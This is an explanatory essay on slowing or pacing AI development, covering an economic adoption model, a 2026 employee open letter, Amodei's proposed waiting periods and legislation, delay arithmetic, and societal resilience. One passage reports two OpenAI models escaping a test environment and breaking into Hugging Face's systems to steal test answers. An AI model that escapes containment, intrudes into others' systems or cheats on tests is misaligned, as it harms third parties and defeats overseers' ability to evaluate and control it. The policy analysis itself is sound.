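The sector's yearly output is Q_O with the old technology and Q_N with the new one, and these outputs grow at rates g_O and g_N. The current chance that a disaster lies ahead is μ. If one does, it strikes in any given year with probability λ, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back to the old technology. The damage each year is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate, which gives later losses less weight.

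In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is 50% and the discount rate is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table covers a sector where the damage would be three times output, and sets that sector's output with the old technology at 100 in the year shown.

| | Year 20, new technology grows 2.6% a year | Year 40, new technology grows 2.6% a year | Year 40, new technology grows 3.8% a year |
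|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output this year | 13 | 27 | 105 |
| Chance that a disaster lies ahead | 8.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Chance that a disaster traps the sector this year | 0.21% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Total loss if that happens | 21,100 | 23,200 | 210,400 |
| Expected loss from this year's risk | 44 | 19 | 172 |
| Best choice | Wait | Switch | Wait |

This sector should switch after about 35 years if growth is slower and about 48 if it is faster, even though waiting loses far more output in the faster case. Across all sectors, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. The wait is longer because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a delay matters little by comparison.

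This result depends on the assumption that damage grows forever. When damage grows by 3.8% a year and the discount rate is 4%, all future damage counts as much as 500 years of damage at today's level. If people could repair the damage and switch back within ten years, the expected loss in the last column would fall from 172 to about 4, and the sector should switch. A long wait therefore makes much more sense when the harm can't be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth should speed up adoption where the potential damage is small.

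They also assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If people instead learn mainly by using the technology, keeping it out of every sector teaches them little, and early use in a few low-risk sectors would be more informative. Such early use fits the authors' preferred policy when taxes can't differ by sector, which is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the most dangerous ones wait. Left to themselves, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm, and sometimes the most harmful uses are the most profitable.

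The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets harmless uses go ahead without permission. But it works poorly for the disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, since no payment can undo them.

### The letter from AI companies' employees

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

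The signatories wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

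The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But only a small minority of employees signed. A count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* puts the share at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter shows that many senior people were worried, but not what most employees think.

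Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the case for involving the government in a slowdown. A company can take the lead by carrying on while its rivals slow down, and it falls behind if it slows down alone. Each company therefore has a reason to race even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law.

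OpenAI endorsed the letter and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed this need with White House officials. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, went further in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter understated the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares objects that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would close it, not praise the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz replies that the letter needed softer wording to get so many signatures.

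### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and a more capable group of models that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.
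2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The other steps depend on rivals and governments.

At the end of November, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the details.

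| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unsafe ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators work inside every leading company |
| A speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models |
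| Pacing the frontier | Models may pass certain levels of capability only if safety and security improve as well |

He wants this law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability. In June he had also proposed help for displaced workers, including, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by taking a lower-paid job.

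Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Some critics, though, think he asks for too little. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts that careful management is enough to make AI safe.

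The US government had already interrupted or delayed access to AI models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The officials acted with few published rules. Amodei writes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has advocated steps similar to those he proposes in an accord on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

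| Measure | What it limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Nothing directly | A request to the US government |
| Restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Release | Binding while they lasted |
| Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period | Development, through the use of new models in AI research | A voluntary experiment |
| A 60-to-90-day waiting period for all leading companies | Development, in the same way | A proposal for Congress |
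| Government power to block unsafe models | Training, internal use and release | A proposal for Congress |

The only binding limits in the table therefore concerned release. The July letter, by contrast, was mainly about what happens inside companies before release.

### How much time a waiting period gains

The waiting period works by making companies do their research with older AI. If models double in usefulness every four months, a model that is two months old is about 71% as useful as the newest one:

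2^(−2/4) ≈ 0.71

If progress speeds up until models double in usefulness every month, the two-month-old model is only 25% as useful as the newest one. The same rule therefore slows research more as progress accelerates.

Even so, the total delay looks modest. Lifland, of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If every company kept to Anthropic's 14-day version throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days.

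Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If these estimates are even roughly right, his waiting period alone would gain about a third of a year, well short of that goal. The two analyses agree partly because they share a model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

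### The case for a pause and an international deal

Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. They want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would want American companies to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

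Their argument rests on the point that a country that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead, whatever speed it chooses, unless it is willing to fall behind or can slow its rival too. Suppose a country is six months ahead and halves its speed while its rival carries on as before. The rival closes half a month of the gap every month, so the lead is gone after a year. In that year, the leader does what would otherwise have taken six months, so it gains six months.

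Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips to extend the American lead, which could allow a longer slowdown. It is uncertain whether the restrictions would make China less willing to cooperate or, if it expects to lose the race, more willing.

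They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would give a company permission only if it can show that its model is safe enough. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, partly because nobody can yet reliably assess a model's risks. An inspector can count chips without judging what a model might do. But a cap also holds back harmless research, and it may become less effective if researchers with fewer chips find more efficient methods.

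### What delay costs

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI brings cures sooner, delaying it will mean that some people die before they can be cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares creating superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

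Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, but would live 1,400 years if superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy young adult. If p is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it gives people more expected years of life whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept such a risk, because waiting can reduce it. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, since safety research is most productive at that point.

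His calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to them should accept a much longer delay. The 1,400-year figure is speculative. The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent, since few patients would want a surgeon to operate without asking them.

Even if only people alive today count, a fairly small gain in safety can justify a year's delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence would end all of those deaths if it went well, and there is a 20% chance that it would kill everyone. Waiting a year then saves more lives than it costs if it reduces that chance below

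1 − 0.80 / 0.9925 ≈ 19.4%

So a year of waiting has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Whether someone should favour waiting depends on whether they expect safety research to make that much progress in the extra year. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but cautions its advocates that new evidence could make a particular slowdown unjustified, even while serious risks remain. It also argues that safety research has to continue whether or not development slows.

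A slowdown also gives rivals time to catch up, including developers who publish models for anyone to download. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these open-weight models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If leading companies delayed a model by four months because it was too dangerous to release, a downloadable model of similar ability might come out before the delay ended.

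The real gap is probably larger, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Some followers train their models on the output of leading ones, a practice called distillation, so they may slow down when the leaders do.

Rules can also protect leading companies, because large companies can more easily afford evaluators and months of delay than small ones. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a 24 July letter in which companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon defended open-weight models. They argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, while open models let outsiders look for faults. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing services, so they benefit when more companies build AI, while Anthropic benefits from limits on open competitors. These interests don't show that the arguments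 are wrong. A law could reduce large companies' advantage by applying only to the few developers with the most capable models, as Amodei's proposals mostly do.

### What to do with the extra time

In his September essay, Amodei asks of any slowdown, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when a large group of researchers called for a six-month pause. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the problem directly.

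This is a reasonable answer for safety research, but people have other uses for the time. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions better security around biology laboratories, and Amodei adds public debate about how to use AI. A 60-day wait might gain 126 days, which would help some of these tasks much more than others.

| Task | How fast it has gone | What 126 days would allow |
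|---|---|---|
| Moving displaced workers into other jobs | 2.7% a year in Lehr and Restrepo's estimate | Under 1% of the workers |
| Changing a law | Eight months for the EU to postpone parts of its AI Act | About half the process |
| Examining a company from inside | Eleven weeks for METR's study of Anthropic | One study, with seven weeks to act on it |
| Making AI reliably safe | Unknown, though Amodei hopes a year or two would help greatly | About a third of a year |

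A short delay helps evaluators most, because their work takes weeks or months. It does almost nothing for workers, who would need years to adapt and whose jobs depend more on how employers use AI than on when a laboratory finishes its next model.

Under the waiting period Amodei describes, companies couldn't use a new model to make future models more capable, but they could still use it for safety research. This is an advantage over a plain delay, because researchers could spend two or three months using the newest AI to look for ways to control it before anyone used it to build its successor. The distinction between safety and capability research would be hard to enforce, because better methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful.

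Extra time can also go to waste. A company that has to wait could spend that time preparing a larger training run, then make up much of the delay once the wait ends. To prevent this, a law could require the company to commit staff and computing power to safety work, and evaluators inside the company could check that it did.

### Making society harder to harm

Slowing or staging AI limits what it can do or who can use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments should also reduce the harm that follows from a given level of AI. Limits on developers block good uses along with bad ones, and become harder to enforce as more developers can build advanced models. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three ways to reduce harm: making harmful use less likely, stopping it from doing damage, and repairing the damage afterwards.

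Take criminals who use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives and ask for money. Suppose they make 1,000 calls, 10% of the calls work, and each victim loses $5,000, for a total of $500,000. Prosecutions could cut the number of calls to 800. Banks could halve the success rate by delaying unusual transfers, and they could recover half of the stolen money. Losses would then fall to

800 × 5% × $2,500 = $100,000

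If the number of calls doubled every six months, losses would return to $500,000 after about 14 months. In this example, ordinary precautions gain more time than a 60-day waiting period would, without slowing AI research. But banks and police would have to keep improving them.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to measure how well a country could cope with AI. It adapts methods from disaster research and uses indicators of how exposed a society is to harm, how well it can respond when something goes wrong, and how well it can change over the longer term. The same AI model may be riskier in a country whose hospitals have no backup systems than in one whose hospitals can restore their records overnight. Developers could use the indicators to decide where and how to release a model, and governments could use them to find their countries' weakest points. The indicators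 still need testing against real incidents, because a country may score well but respond badly.

Staged release combines slowing AI with preparing for it. Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a few organisations after finding that it could exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Giving defenders access first lets them repair such flaws before attackers have a similar model. This works only if software owners install the repairs during that head start, which may last just a few months before open-weight models catch up.

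Some preparation can start before anyone knows which rules AI will need. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments facing the kind of dilemma Collingridge described should start now to build the capacity to act. More than 200 economists, AI researchers and others also called for immediate preparation, in a statement described in CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). Hiring experts and strengthening hospitals' computer systems would be worthwhile even if AI progress slowed on its own.

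Society can't absorb some harms, however well it prepares. Banks can refund stolen money, but nobody could repair the damage if people permanently lost control of AI. Societal resilience is therefore a partial substitute for pacing when the risk is fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, but a weak one when a single failure could be irreversible.

### Which measure solves which problem

| Problem | Measures that address it | Main weakness |
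|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | A temporary tax on automation, wage insurance | Hard to tell which uses of AI replace people |
| Late rules | Keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors at first, government experts hired in advance | Officials have to guess where the danger is |
| Overloaded reviewers | Longer gaps between models, more evaluators with inside access | Too few qualified people |
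| Unsolved safety research | Waiting periods, limits on AI research, an international pause | Rivals may not join, and nobody knows how long the work will take |
| Misuse that gets past the rules | Stronger defences, quick recovery, early access for defenders | Little help if the harm is irreversible |

A measure that eases one problem can make another worse. For instance, if Congress required an outside audit of every new frontier model, evaluators who are already short of time would have more work. Congress could avoid overloading them by funding more evaluators before the requirement took effect, or by letting the waiting period run until they had finished.
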